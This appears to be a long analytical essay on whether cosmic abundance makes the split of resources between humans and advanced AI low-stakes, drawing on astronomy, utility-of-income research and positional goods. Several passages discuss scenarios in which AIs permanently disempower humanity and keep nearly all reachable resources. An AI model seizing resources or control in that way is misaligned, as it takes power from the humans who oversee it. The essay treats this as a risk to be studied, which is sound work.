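# Whether cosmic abundance makes the division of resources between humans and AI low-stakes

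## The argument from abundance and the quantities behind it

The argument from abundance is that space has so many resources that it matters little how humans and advanced artificial intelligence divide them, so long as humans get some. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as falls on Earth, and a civilization with fast enough spacecraft could reach billions of other galaxies. A billionth of these resources would make every person alive rich, and AIs that held the rest would have almost as much as if they held everything.

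In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done, and work out what would follow. In their scenario, it could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and so would quickly bring technology towards the limits of what is feasible. Self-replicating spacecraft would then give access to resources far beyond Earth.

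Those resources are usually called the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. A share is a fraction of that total, and an absolute holding is the amount that fraction comes to. The argument depends on this distinction, because a share that seems insultingly small can still be a larger holding than any in human history.

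### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The total is vast.
2. A tiny share of it meets what humans want.
3. Leaving humans that share costs AIs almost nothing.
4. AIs will grant what costs them almost nothing.
5. Humans will keep what AIs have granted them.

Therefore the division of resources between humans and AIs is low-stakes.

Astronomical observations can be used to test whether the total supply of resources is vast. What humans and AIs want also affects whether a tiny share would satisfy humans and whether AIs would miss it. Astronomy reveals very little about whether AIs would be generous or whether humans could keep what they were given, and casual versions of the argument often omit both questions.

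One such version is the expectation that superintelligence will leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argues against it in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He says the claim is common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They reason that the solar system is big, so AIs will have no use for one small planet. This argument goes from the size of the solar system to the safety of humans without considering what the AIs care about.

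Others hope that humans and AI can make a deal, a hope that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom stated early and clearly in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally. Some digital minds might draw far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to such digital minds, or give 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make so much wealth possible. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on the split in advance. Shulman and Bostrom add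 that describing such a future is easier than finding an arrangement that ensures neither side can later trample the other.

People also use the argument to calm fears about inequality. They reason that if the poorest person owns a star, it hardly matters that somebody else owns a million. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that some dimensions of economic inequality may become irrelevant in a world with superintelligence. But they offer it only as an example of the kind of conclusion their method could yield, and in the same sentence they suggest that other dimensions may matter more than they do today.

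### Low-stakes for whom

The conclusion can mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

For living humans, the division is low-stakes if their lives would go about as well with a tiny share of the resources as with all of them. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90% or more is a claim of this kind, based on a judgement about human wants rather than a calculation.

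The division is low-stakes for an AI if it would get nearly as much of what it wants after giving up the share. If the value it gets is proportional to its resources, giving up 0.01% of them loses it 0.01% of the value.

Measured by the value of the whole future, the division is low-stakes only if the cosmic endowment produces about as much good whoever holds it, which depends on what the holders do with it. The split between humans and digital minds does well by utilitarian standards because Shulman and Bostrom assume that the digital minds lead extremely good lives. If the AIs instead filled the galaxies with something of no worth to anyone, the split would still be 99.99% to 0.01% and humans might still be rich, but nearly all the good the endowment could have produced would be lost.

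*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's long-run prospects, describes an outcome in which these senses diverge. It assumes that AIs will have at least slight goodwill towards humans, perhaps from training on human writing. They keep humanity alive and well provided for within whatever resources they allot to it, but permanently keep almost the entire cosmic endowment for themselves. People alive at the time may live comfortably. The essay still treats the loss of the endowment as enormous, and weighs it against any benefit from getting superintelligence sooner.

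### The Sun and the Earth

The nearest large resource is sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and this is a well-measured quantity. Earth's part of it follows from geometry. The planet blocks a disc with a radius R of about 6,400 kilometres, and by the time sunlight has travelled the distance d of 150 million kilometres it has spread over a whole sphere. The fraction that Earth catches is the area of the disc over the area of the sphere:

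πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little under half a billionth, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Humanity uses only a tiny fraction of this. The philosopher Toby Ord puts human energy use at about 12 trillion watts in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of the physical limits on civilizations. That is somewhat low for today, but even twice that much would be less than one part in 5,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

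To collect the rest, a civilization would need a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors orbiting the Sun that captures most of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg describe one design, in which thin mirrors concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The collectors orbit independently, so the structure does not have to bear great forces and can be built from ordinary materials. The planet Mercury could supply these materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that about a third of the captured energy becomes useful work, which lowers the usable total without changing its order of magnitude.

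A billionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice what Earth receives and some 30,000 times what humanity uses on Ord's figure. Even a trillionth would be about 30 times present use, but it is only about a five-hundredth of the sunlight that Earth receives, so AIs that left humans no more than that would have to shade the planet. If people want to go on living on Earth as it is, under natural light, they need at least the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output that the planet already receives. Inside the solar system, the argument from abundance therefore has a smaller margin than figures like a billionth or a trillionth suggest.

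Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same comparison in *How to Make the Future Better*, which says that energy from across the solar system could be roughly a billion times the sunlight reaching Earth. It adds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

### Why the total is finite

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, but the distances between clusters keep growing. Ord uses the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration, and finds that these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

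Light that leaves Earth today will never slow down, but because space is expanding, it will take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next. It will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. Since nothing travels faster than light, a sphere of that radius contains everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever affect. Astronomers call the edge of this sphere the event horizon. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to Earth. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deepest images are farther away than that, so no one from Earth can ever reach them, even though we can see them as they once were.

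The sphere's radius also shrinks by about one light year each year, measured against the galaxies. Ord estimates that roughly three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the total. In about 150 billion years, only the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies gravitationally bound to it, known as the Local Group, will remain within reach.

The division is a real question because the resources within reach are finite, so every star that humans hold is one that AIs do not. If the supply within reach were unlimited, both could in principle keep expanding without permanently taking anything from each other.

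The limit depends on a cosmological model that Ord calls well supported but not settled. He explains how the result changes with the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. A ratio of –1 means dark energy is constant, and measurements put the ratio within about 10% of that value. The reachable total is still finite for any ratio between –1 and –1/3. Outside that range, the future of the universe would be very different, and the limit would have to be recalculated.

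### Counting galaxies and stars

How much of the sphere a civilization can use depends heavily on how fast its probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes coasting after launch could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies if launched at 99% of the speed of light, about 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the whole affectable sphere. His figure is higher partly because he takes light itself as the limit, while a coasting probe gradually loses speed to the expansion of space. This difference alone nearly doubles his volume. He also uses a higher density of galaxies, since Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones.

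Star counts vary more, from 10¹⁸ to 10²³, a factor of 100,000. A figure that often appears in discussions of AI is 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which Yudkowsky (2017) gives in a short reference entry, *Cosmic endowment*. This is about 100 billion stars for each of Armstrong and Sandberg's four billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* contains an independent estimate that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass 2 × 10²¹ stars. Ord's range is 10²¹ to 10²³. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a lower range, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, to Bostrom.

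The table divides three possible shares among the eight billion people alive today. The middle column uses 4 × 10²⁰ stars, and the last two columns show the extremes.

| Share left to humans | Stars in the share (of 4 × 10²⁰) | Holding per person (of 4 × 10²⁰) | Holding per person if the total is 10¹⁸ | Holding per person if the total is 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth (10⁻⁴) | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million stars | 12,500 stars | 1.25 billion stars |
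| One billionth (10⁻⁹) | 400 billion | 50 stars | 1 star for every 8 people | 12,500 stars |
| One trillionth (10⁻¹²) | 400 million | 1 star for every 20 people | 1 star for every 8,000 people | 12.5 stars |

On the middle estimate, a billionth of the endowment is more than the whole Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's count. Even the smallest amount in the table, one star for every 8,000 people, is large by present standards, since all of humanity now lives on less than a billionth of one star's light.

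Ord estimates that the average reachable star has about half the Sun's mass, so a typical one is much dimmer than the Sun. The table also divides by today's population. If the population grew a thousandfold while its total share stayed fixed, 50 stars per person would become one star for every 20 people.

Stars are also a rough unit for measuring resources. Ord points out that a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its life, whereas matter falling into a black hole can radiate 5.7%. A civilization that mastered such methods could get far more energy from each star than the star emits as light. But dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up about 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. These facts could raise or lower the total by a large factor, but they don't change how it is divided, and the argument depends only on the total being very large.

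### Other claimants

Alien civilizations could reach some of these galaxies first. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies whose probes could have reached Earth by now. The count is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. There is no sign that any probes came, which is some evidence that expanding civilizations are rare.

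The strength of that evidence depends on how visible such a civilization would be. An empty sky doesn't rule out one that is already on its way. Ord observes that a civilization spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its first light did, leaving almost no time to detect it. A patient one could also delay conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity would arrive too late to warn anyone in the civilization's path.

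If other civilizations exist, each would presumably spread until it met the next. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* holds that a worthwhile part of the reachable universe would still be open to whoever sets out from Earth, since no other civilization would have better technology when they met. If the others took all but a thousandth of the reachable stars, humans with a billionth of the remainder would have one star for every 20 people instead of 50 stars each, and the AIs' holdings would fall in the same proportion. On the middle estimate, then, the total could shrink by 99.9% and still be vast in the sense that the argument requires.

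## How well off a tiny share would leave humans

The second premise is that a tiny share of the total would give humans what they want. Carl Shulman estimated what such a share could amount to in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He measured wealth by how much work machines could do for each person, starting from the sunlight that reaches Earth.

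### Fifty thousand minds per person

Shulman supposes that machines harvest 5% or 10% of Earth's sunlight, which would give every person about a million watts, several hundred times what the average person uses now. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could run 50,000 "human brain equivalents". The same energy could instead power 10,000 human-sized robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Brains and bodies already work at these rates, so physics allows such efficiency, though engineers would still have to match it.

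Shulman values this thinking at the wages of skilled professionals. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A machine that worked at that rate for the 8,760 hours in a year would do $876,000 worth of work, which he rounds to $1 million. Fifty thousand such machines for each human being would do about $50 billion worth of work per person each year.

If machines harvested the rest of the Sun's light equally well, they would have about 2 billion times as much energy. Each person's share would then be worth 10²⁰ dollars a year, and a billionth of that share would be worth $100 billion a year. In physical terms, that billionth would be 2 million watts and 100,000 brain equivalents.

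A trillionth would still be worth $100 million a year per person by the same method, but it would supply each person with only 2,000 watts. The average person already uses about 1,500 watts, according to Ord's figure for humanity's energy use. Nearly all of the $100 million therefore comes from the assumption that 20 watts will power the work of a highly paid professional. People with a trillionth would have plenty of advice, medicine and entertainment, but not much more heating, steel or transport than they have today.

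### Why today's prices overstate the gain

Skilled people can charge $100 an hour because there are few of them. If everyone had 50,000 machine minds, nobody would pay that much for one more hour of thinking, so the total would be less than $50 billion.

Shulman gives the example of human "computers", people whose job was to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as those people did, but the extra arithmetic is not worth billions of times their wages, because the other things needed to use it did not grow as fast. He expects broader AI to run into this problem less, since it would expand nearly every kind of work at once. Even then, people would meet their most urgent wants first and spend each further hour of labour on something that mattered less to them.

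Pricing the energy instead of the thinking gives a much lower value. At today's electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, two million watts for a year would cost about $1.75 million, compared with $100 billion for the same holding at today's wages. Neither figure is a forecast, because both prices would change. But they differ by a factor of more than 50,000, so the $100 billion should be read as a measure of how much labour people would have rather than how much better their lives would be.

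Even so, people would be much better off. When people work for each other, an hour of work buys, on average, an hour of someone else's time, so only the rich can employ a staff. Shulman gives the example of a robot nanny. Round-the-clock care for one child takes a team of people, which most parents could never afford. A machine could provide it alone, with the skill of the best teachers and medical training for emergencies. A small share of the solar system would let every family have this, along with services that no one can buy today.

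### A moon for everyone

In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to inequality between humans in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was responding to a fear, common among well-off people in Silicon Valley, that AI will soon make human work worthless and leave anyone who isn't very rich by then in a "permanent underclass".

Alexander thinks most futures end either in the death of everyone or in plenty for everyone. He sees a narrow range of cases between these in which a few oligarchs take nearly everything, but he argues that even then the losers would be fine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case Alexander sees is owning a moon, made habitable for humans, in one of Amodei's galaxies.

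Even a tiny share of cosmic resources could be large for each person. A tenth of a single galaxy with 100 billion stars is 10 billion stars, which is more than one for each person alive. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that otherwise warns about inequality, gives a similar example involving billionaires' wealth. If American billionaires' wealth grew about 70,000-fold, measured by what it buys for human needs, and they then gave 1% of it to people abroad, the gift could provide the equivalent of $500,000 to every person on Earth.

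Both calculations depend on donors keeping their word and on a legal system that still recognizes the donors' property. *On owning galaxies* criticizes Alexander and others for assuming that property rights will survive the arrival of such powerful AI. That criticism challenges the fifth premise, that humans will keep what they get, but doesn't address how good life with a moon would be.

Alexander also makes fun of someone who spends the last years of the human era chasing money and ends up with a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's. Few people would care about a 20% difference, but in the argument from abundance, the gap between humans and AIs is a factor of a billion or more. Whether humans with a billionth would miss the rest depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

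### How quickly extra wealth loses value

Economists use the word utility for a number that stands for how well off someone is. Marginal utility is the amount that one more dollar adds. It normally falls as people get richer, and Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, describe the fall with a single number, ρ (rho). If y is income, utility is

u = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), or u = log y when ρ = 1

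and the marginal utility of a dollar is proportional to 1/y^ρ. When ρ is 0, utility is linear and every dollar is worth the same. When ρ is 1, utility is logarithmic. A dollar is then worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 a year as to someone on $100,000, and every doubling of income adds the same amount. When ρ is above 1, utility is bounded: there is a ceiling that no amount of money can exceed.

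Suppose someone's income rises from $10,000 to $100 billion a year, and then rises another millionfold. On the logarithmic curve, the first rise adds 16.1 units (the natural logarithm of ten million) and the second adds 13.8. The second gain is 86% of the first, so a person with $100 billion a year still has a great deal to gain. With a ρ of 1.26, the second gain is only about 1.5% of the first.

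The table gives the results for several values of ρ. Its last column tests the premise by comparing the rise from $10,000 to $100 billion with the rise from $10,000 to the 10²⁰ dollars that the whole solar system would provide.

| ρ | Worth of an extra dollar once income is ten times higher | Gain from the further millionfold rise, relative to the first gain | Part of the possible gain that a billionth provides |
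|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/8 | 370% | 10% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1/10 | 86% | 44% |
| 1.19 | 1/15 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 1.26 | 1/18 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 1.34 | 1/22 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.00001% | over 99.9999% |

If ρ is 2, humans would be almost as well off with a billionth of the resources as with all of them. Their interest would be satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. If utility is logarithmic, a billionth gives them less than half the utility they would get from everything.

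On the logarithmic curve, the loss depends only on the share someone receives. Someone left with a billionth loses the logarithm of a billion, or 20.7 units, whether the total is one solar system or a billion galaxies. That is more than the gain from going from $10,000 to $100 billion a year. If the total is vast, as the first premise holds, humans with a tiny share would be rich, but a larger total would not reduce what they give up.

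The price problem also affects this estimate. If a billionth of the solar system were worth $1.75 million a year, the value of its electricity, it would provide about three-quarters of the possible gain at a ρ of 1.26, instead of 98.5%.

### What surveys of well-being can tell us

Layard and colleagues' central estimate is 1.26. They took six large surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, in which people reported their income and rated their happiness or satisfaction with life, and found the ρ that best fitted the answers. Estimates from the individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. When they allowed for the possibility that people use the rating scale unevenly, the combined estimate fell to 1.24.

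Other researchers find that the logarithmic curve fits well. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Average well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was nearly the same above $80,000 a year as below it, so going from $20,000 to $60,000 is associated with the same improvement as going from $60,000 to $180,000.

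This contradicted Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's well-known 2010 report that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three report that happiness levels off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rises faster above $100,000 than below it.

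Even the levelling off among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no strong evidence of flattening, and very few observations above $200,000.

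All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of incomes. In Killingsworth's main study, only 1.2% of people had household incomes above $500,000, and he counted them all as earning $625,000. His sample began at $10,000, so it spans a factor of about 60, while going from $10,000 to $100 billion is a factor of ten million. Layard and colleagues left out people whose incomes were far from what their circumstances predicted, and they assumed that ρ is the same at every income.

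Surveys can easily fail to distinguish the two curves at ordinary incomes. With a ρ of 1.26, going from $60,000 to $180,000 adds about 75% as much well-being as going from $20,000 to $60,000, while on the logarithmic curve it adds just as much. But the curves differ far more at extreme incomes. A millionfold rise above $100 billion adds 1.5% as much well-being as going from $10,000 to $100 billion if ρ is 1.26, and 86% as much on the logarithmic curve.

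In a later, self-published study, *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared his large sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), people worth millions or billions rated their satisfaction with life between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 a year. This is evidence against a low ceiling on the happiness money can bring, but people who become very rich may differ from others in ways that also make them happier.

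Happiness cannot keep rising with the logarithm of income forever, because the scale stops at 100. In the 2023 analysis, the median person in a household with an income of $250,000 was about five points happier than the median person in one with $15,000, or roughly four points for each tenfold rise in income. At that rate, the sixteen tenfold rises from $10,000 to 10²⁰ dollars would add 65 points to a median that is already above 50, taking it past 100.

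This may reflect the rating scale rather than well-being. People rate their lives against the lives they can imagine, so someone with options that no one has today might mean something quite different by a score of 100. The surveys also compare people who live in the same society, so part of what they measure may be the pleasure of having more than others. For ordinary human wants at today's lifespans, a bounded curve seems more plausible to me than a logarithmic one that keeps rising through sixteen orders of magnitude, but no survey has covered incomes anywhere near high enough to settle the question.

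### Growing numbers

These figures all assume today's population, and steady growth would eventually use up a share of any size.

A billionth of the solar system would give each living person 2 million watts. A human body needs about 100 watts, so this energy could keep at most 20,000 times today's population alive, even if people used it for nothing else. Growing at 1% a year, the population would reach that limit in about 1,000 years.

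If humans held the entire solar system, they would reach the same limit after about 3,100 years. A billion times the resources would give them only about 2,100 more years of growth. Spreading to other stars would not remove the problem, because the volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth always overtakes that eventually.

The population need not grow this way. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have become richer. But a group that kept having large families would make up more and more of the population, so a low average birth rate today does not guarantee one in a thousand years. Digital minds could multiply much faster, because copying one takes only hardware and energy. If humans came to live as digital minds and their numbers doubled every year, they would multiply 20,000-fold in less than 15 years. A tiny share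 would therefore keep people rich only if they limited their numbers, and a large share would only delay the need to do so somewhat.

### Very long lives

The utility curves measure the value of income in a given year, not how many years a person will live. This omission matters a great deal for someone who lives on a fixed stock of fuel or other stored energy, but hardly at all for someone who lives on a share of sunlight, since the Sun will shine for billions of years and nobody can use up its light early.

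Suppose each person receives a store of energy that would supply 2 million watts for 100,000 years. Someone who wanted it to last a billion years could use only 200 watts on average, enough to power a human body and little else. With a store a million times larger, the same person could use 2 million watts for 100 billion years.

If each extra year of life is as good as the last, twice the resources can support twice as much good life. Extra income adds less and less within any one year, but people can save it for later years, so extra resources remain valuable. Investment could not stretch those resources indefinitely, because the total within reach is finite. For a person who wants to live as long as possible, a tiny share would mean giving up nearly all of the life that the whole could have supported.

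How well off a tiny share would leave humans depends heavily on their discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count later benefits for less than earlier ones. At a rate of 1%, the first 1,000 years account for more than 99.99% of the value of an endless life of constant quality, so a store of resources that lasts 100,000 years is practically as good as one that lasts forever. At a rate of zero, later years count as much as earlier ones.

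## Goods whose value depends on relative position

A person with 2 million watts and 100,000 machine minds is rich by every standard used so far, because those standards don't account for what anyone else has. But the value of some goods, such as rank and influence, depends on how much others have. For these positional goods, only a person's share matters, so a larger cosmic endowment doesn't help.

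### What makes a good positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wanted to explain why rich societies kept pursuing growth that brought them so little satisfaction. He argued that growth first provides food, clothing and shelter, and people then turn to things growth cannot multiply, such as top jobs, unspoilt beaches and houses on the quiet edge of a city.

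Hirsch never gave a short definition of positional goods, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one from his book. It defines them as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all, at least for some time, without a loss of quality. Who gets them depends on how people rank in something else, usually money or qualifications.

The economist Robert Frank, who later developed the idea, calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Tyssedal shows that the two definitions cover different goods. The seashore is fixed in supply, but people enjoy it for itself. Factories can keep making more headphones, but a pair may sound worse to someone who has tried a better one. Both definitions apply to the top places in a ranking, which Frank notes are limited by simple arithmetic.

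People want three kinds of positional good that matter for the division between humans and AIs: rank and the esteem that comes with it, influence over joint decisions, and particular scarce items. Such items, like an old painting or a house on a famous bay, go to the highest bidder.

### Why growth does not supply them

The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* points out that not everyone in a company can be its president, however productive the company becomes. Half the members of any group are in its lower half. For four decades the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether they belong to the lower, working, middle or upper class. Incomes and education rose greatly over that time, yet Bet On It's *40 Years on the Status Treadmill* finds a slight fall in the average answer, and a noticeable one after adjusting for income and education. People now need to achieve more to feel they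 have the same standing.

Influence works the same way. Suppose each party's influence over a joint decision is proportional to its resources. If humans hold h and AIs hold a, humans have h / (h + a) of the influence. Multiplying both holdings by a million leaves that fraction unchanged, so humans with a billionth of the resources would still have a billionth of the influence.

Growth can do a little more for scarce items, because it can provide substitutes for some of them. A civilization that can make a moon habitable can also give it beaches, and many people would accept one of those instead of a beach on Earth. Growth doesn't change who gets an item that has no substitute. If everyone becomes ten times richer, the price of a famous painting rises about tenfold and the same bidder wins.

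Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch never shows why positional scarcity is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. The objection applies here too, because humans would compete for rank and old paintings even if AIs took nothing. Positional goods count against the argument from abundance only if AIs would take some that humans could otherwise have had, or would reduce the value of those humans keep.

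### How much people care about relative income

A simple formula helps to compare the evidence. Let y be someone's income and r the typical income of those with whom they compare themselves, and suppose that

u = log y − β log r

where β (beta) measures how much the comparison matters. If β is 0, people care only about their own income. If β is 1, they care only about the ratio, and a rise that everyone shares does nothing for them.

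In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two hypothetical worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000, with prices the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, the 12-question survey went to 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48% chose the first world. Under the formula, anyone who prefers the first world has a β above one-third.

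The answers varied with the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a digest of the two researchers' findings, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and vacation time as the least positional. In a later survey, health and safety were also among the least positional. A tiny share of cosmic resources could therefore provide long holidays and excellent medicine, and people would lose little from others having more. But these were hypothetical choices, and people may not know how they would feel in either world.

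Erzo Luttmer's 2005 study used actual incomes, matching Americans' self-reported happiness with average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income, which suggests a β close to 1.

If β were 1 everywhere, growth would not make whole countries happier. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that it does not. He reported that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen with average income. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), a review of Hirsch's book, quotes a version of this claim about Western societies in general.

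Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that well-being rises with the logarithm of income about as steeply between countries as within them, and that it doesn't level off in the richest countries. In the formula, the slope within a country is 1 and the slope between countries is 1 − β, so equal slopes imply a β near 0. Easterlin and his colleagues replied in 2010 that the relation between growth and happiness disappears over periods of ten years or more. The dispute is partly about whether to trust comparisons between countries, which differ in much besides income, or comparisons over time, for which there are few long records of happiness. The evidence puts β somewhere between 0 and 1 but is not enough to determine where.

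### Would humans compare themselves with AIs?

The comparison group can matter even more than β. Suppose a person's income rises from $10,000 to $100 billion a year, the value that Shulman's method gives to a billionth of the solar system. If everyone else's income rises equally and people compare themselves only with one another, the gain is 16.1 × (1 − β), which is never negative.

Now suppose there are as many AIs as people, each AI has the 10²⁰ dollars a year that the rest of the solar system would provide, and people compare themselves with the AIs. The gain becomes 16.1 − 36.8β, which is negative for any β above 0.44. A person with a β that high would feel worse off than people do now, despite being richer than anyone alive today. The logarithmic formula probably exaggerates the effect of differences this large, but the sign of the result depends on whether people regard AIs as their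 peers.

Chess suggests that people would not compare themselves with AIs. A computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. People still play, and still admire Magnus Carlsen, the leading player of recent years, for beating other humans. Luttmer's finding that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who socialized with their neighbours also suggests that comparison requires some form of shared life.

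Experiments on exclusivity provide indirect evidence that humans would have little reason to feel triumph or envy toward an AI with no interest in the things they prize. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas describes a study in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. The paper by Imas and Kristóf Madarász reports that the effect disappears when bidders know that the people left out want the good less.

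But chess is unusual because its organizers can keep machines out of human tournaments without losing anything. Surgeons and scientists earn esteem largely by being useful, and a patient who needs an operation will want the better surgeon, human or AI. Even in games, excluding machines can fail to protect the esteem of being the best human. Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, lost a match to a computer in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human player would face an opponent that could not be beaten. Intelligence, where AIs would be furthest ahead, was also among the most positional goods in Solnick and Hemenway's survey.

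AIs may also share people's lives in a way that chess programs do not. Someone who talks to an AI all day, works with it and relies on its judgement might come to care how it regards them. Comparison can also matter without a rival. People who have seen what AIs can experience or make might enjoy their own lives less, just as good headphones can spoil an ordinary pair. The case that people compare themselves with other humans rather than with AIs is stronger for wealth alone, because people are used to living beside owners of vast fortunes whom they never meet. The chess example is weak evidence that people also do so for skill and usefulness.

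### Laine's frozen society

Even if people compare themselves mostly with one another, AI could affect their standing by making their ranking permanent. Rudolf Laine argued this in the essay that used the example of American billionaires giving to everyone on Earth. He accepts that AI could end material want, but fears that it would also end social mobility and most human ambition.

He argues that talent is hard to buy because rich people often can't tell who has it, exceptional people are few, and many of them care more about a mission than about pay. Talented outsiders can therefore beat rich incumbents. AI that replaced human labour would remove this advantage, because anyone with enough money could run many copies of the best AI scientist or entrepreneur. Whoever owned capital at that point would keep their lead, and nobody else could work their way up.

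Laine doubts that politics would undo this, noting that large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and pandemics. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital can compete for status only within their own social circle.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander replied that voters would quite likely tax great fortunes once the economy no longer needed capitalists. If they didn't, distance would still keep rich and poor apart. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so most people might live among others of similar wealth and never meet anyone richer. In a virtual world, a person could even live as the richest inhabitant. Old artefacts and land on Earth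 might remain prestige goods, but he does not consider unequal ownership of those especially harmful.

Alexander also doubts that the order would be so simple. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent everything would have only the next year's payment. People born later would start far behind both of them.

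His reply is persuasive about envy, which weakens when people never meet those who have more, but less so about ambition. Settlers on a comfortable planet who never meet the owner of a thousand galaxies still have no say in what happens in those galaxies. Laine wants people to be able to change the wider world, and neither distance nor a virtual world would give them that ability.

### What would stay scarce

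In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two economists what would remain scarce as AI advanced. They were Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch.

Imas's candidate was what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. A doctor's job could belong to it even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. His essay describes an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. People seemed to think anyone could reproduce the AI's work.

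Trammell expected spending to go mostly to new kinds of machine-made goods. He gave the example of a Mongolian of the distant past trying to imagine great wealth, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Imas agreed that this could happen, and stressed that economists lack the data to say how much people will pay to keep humans involved.

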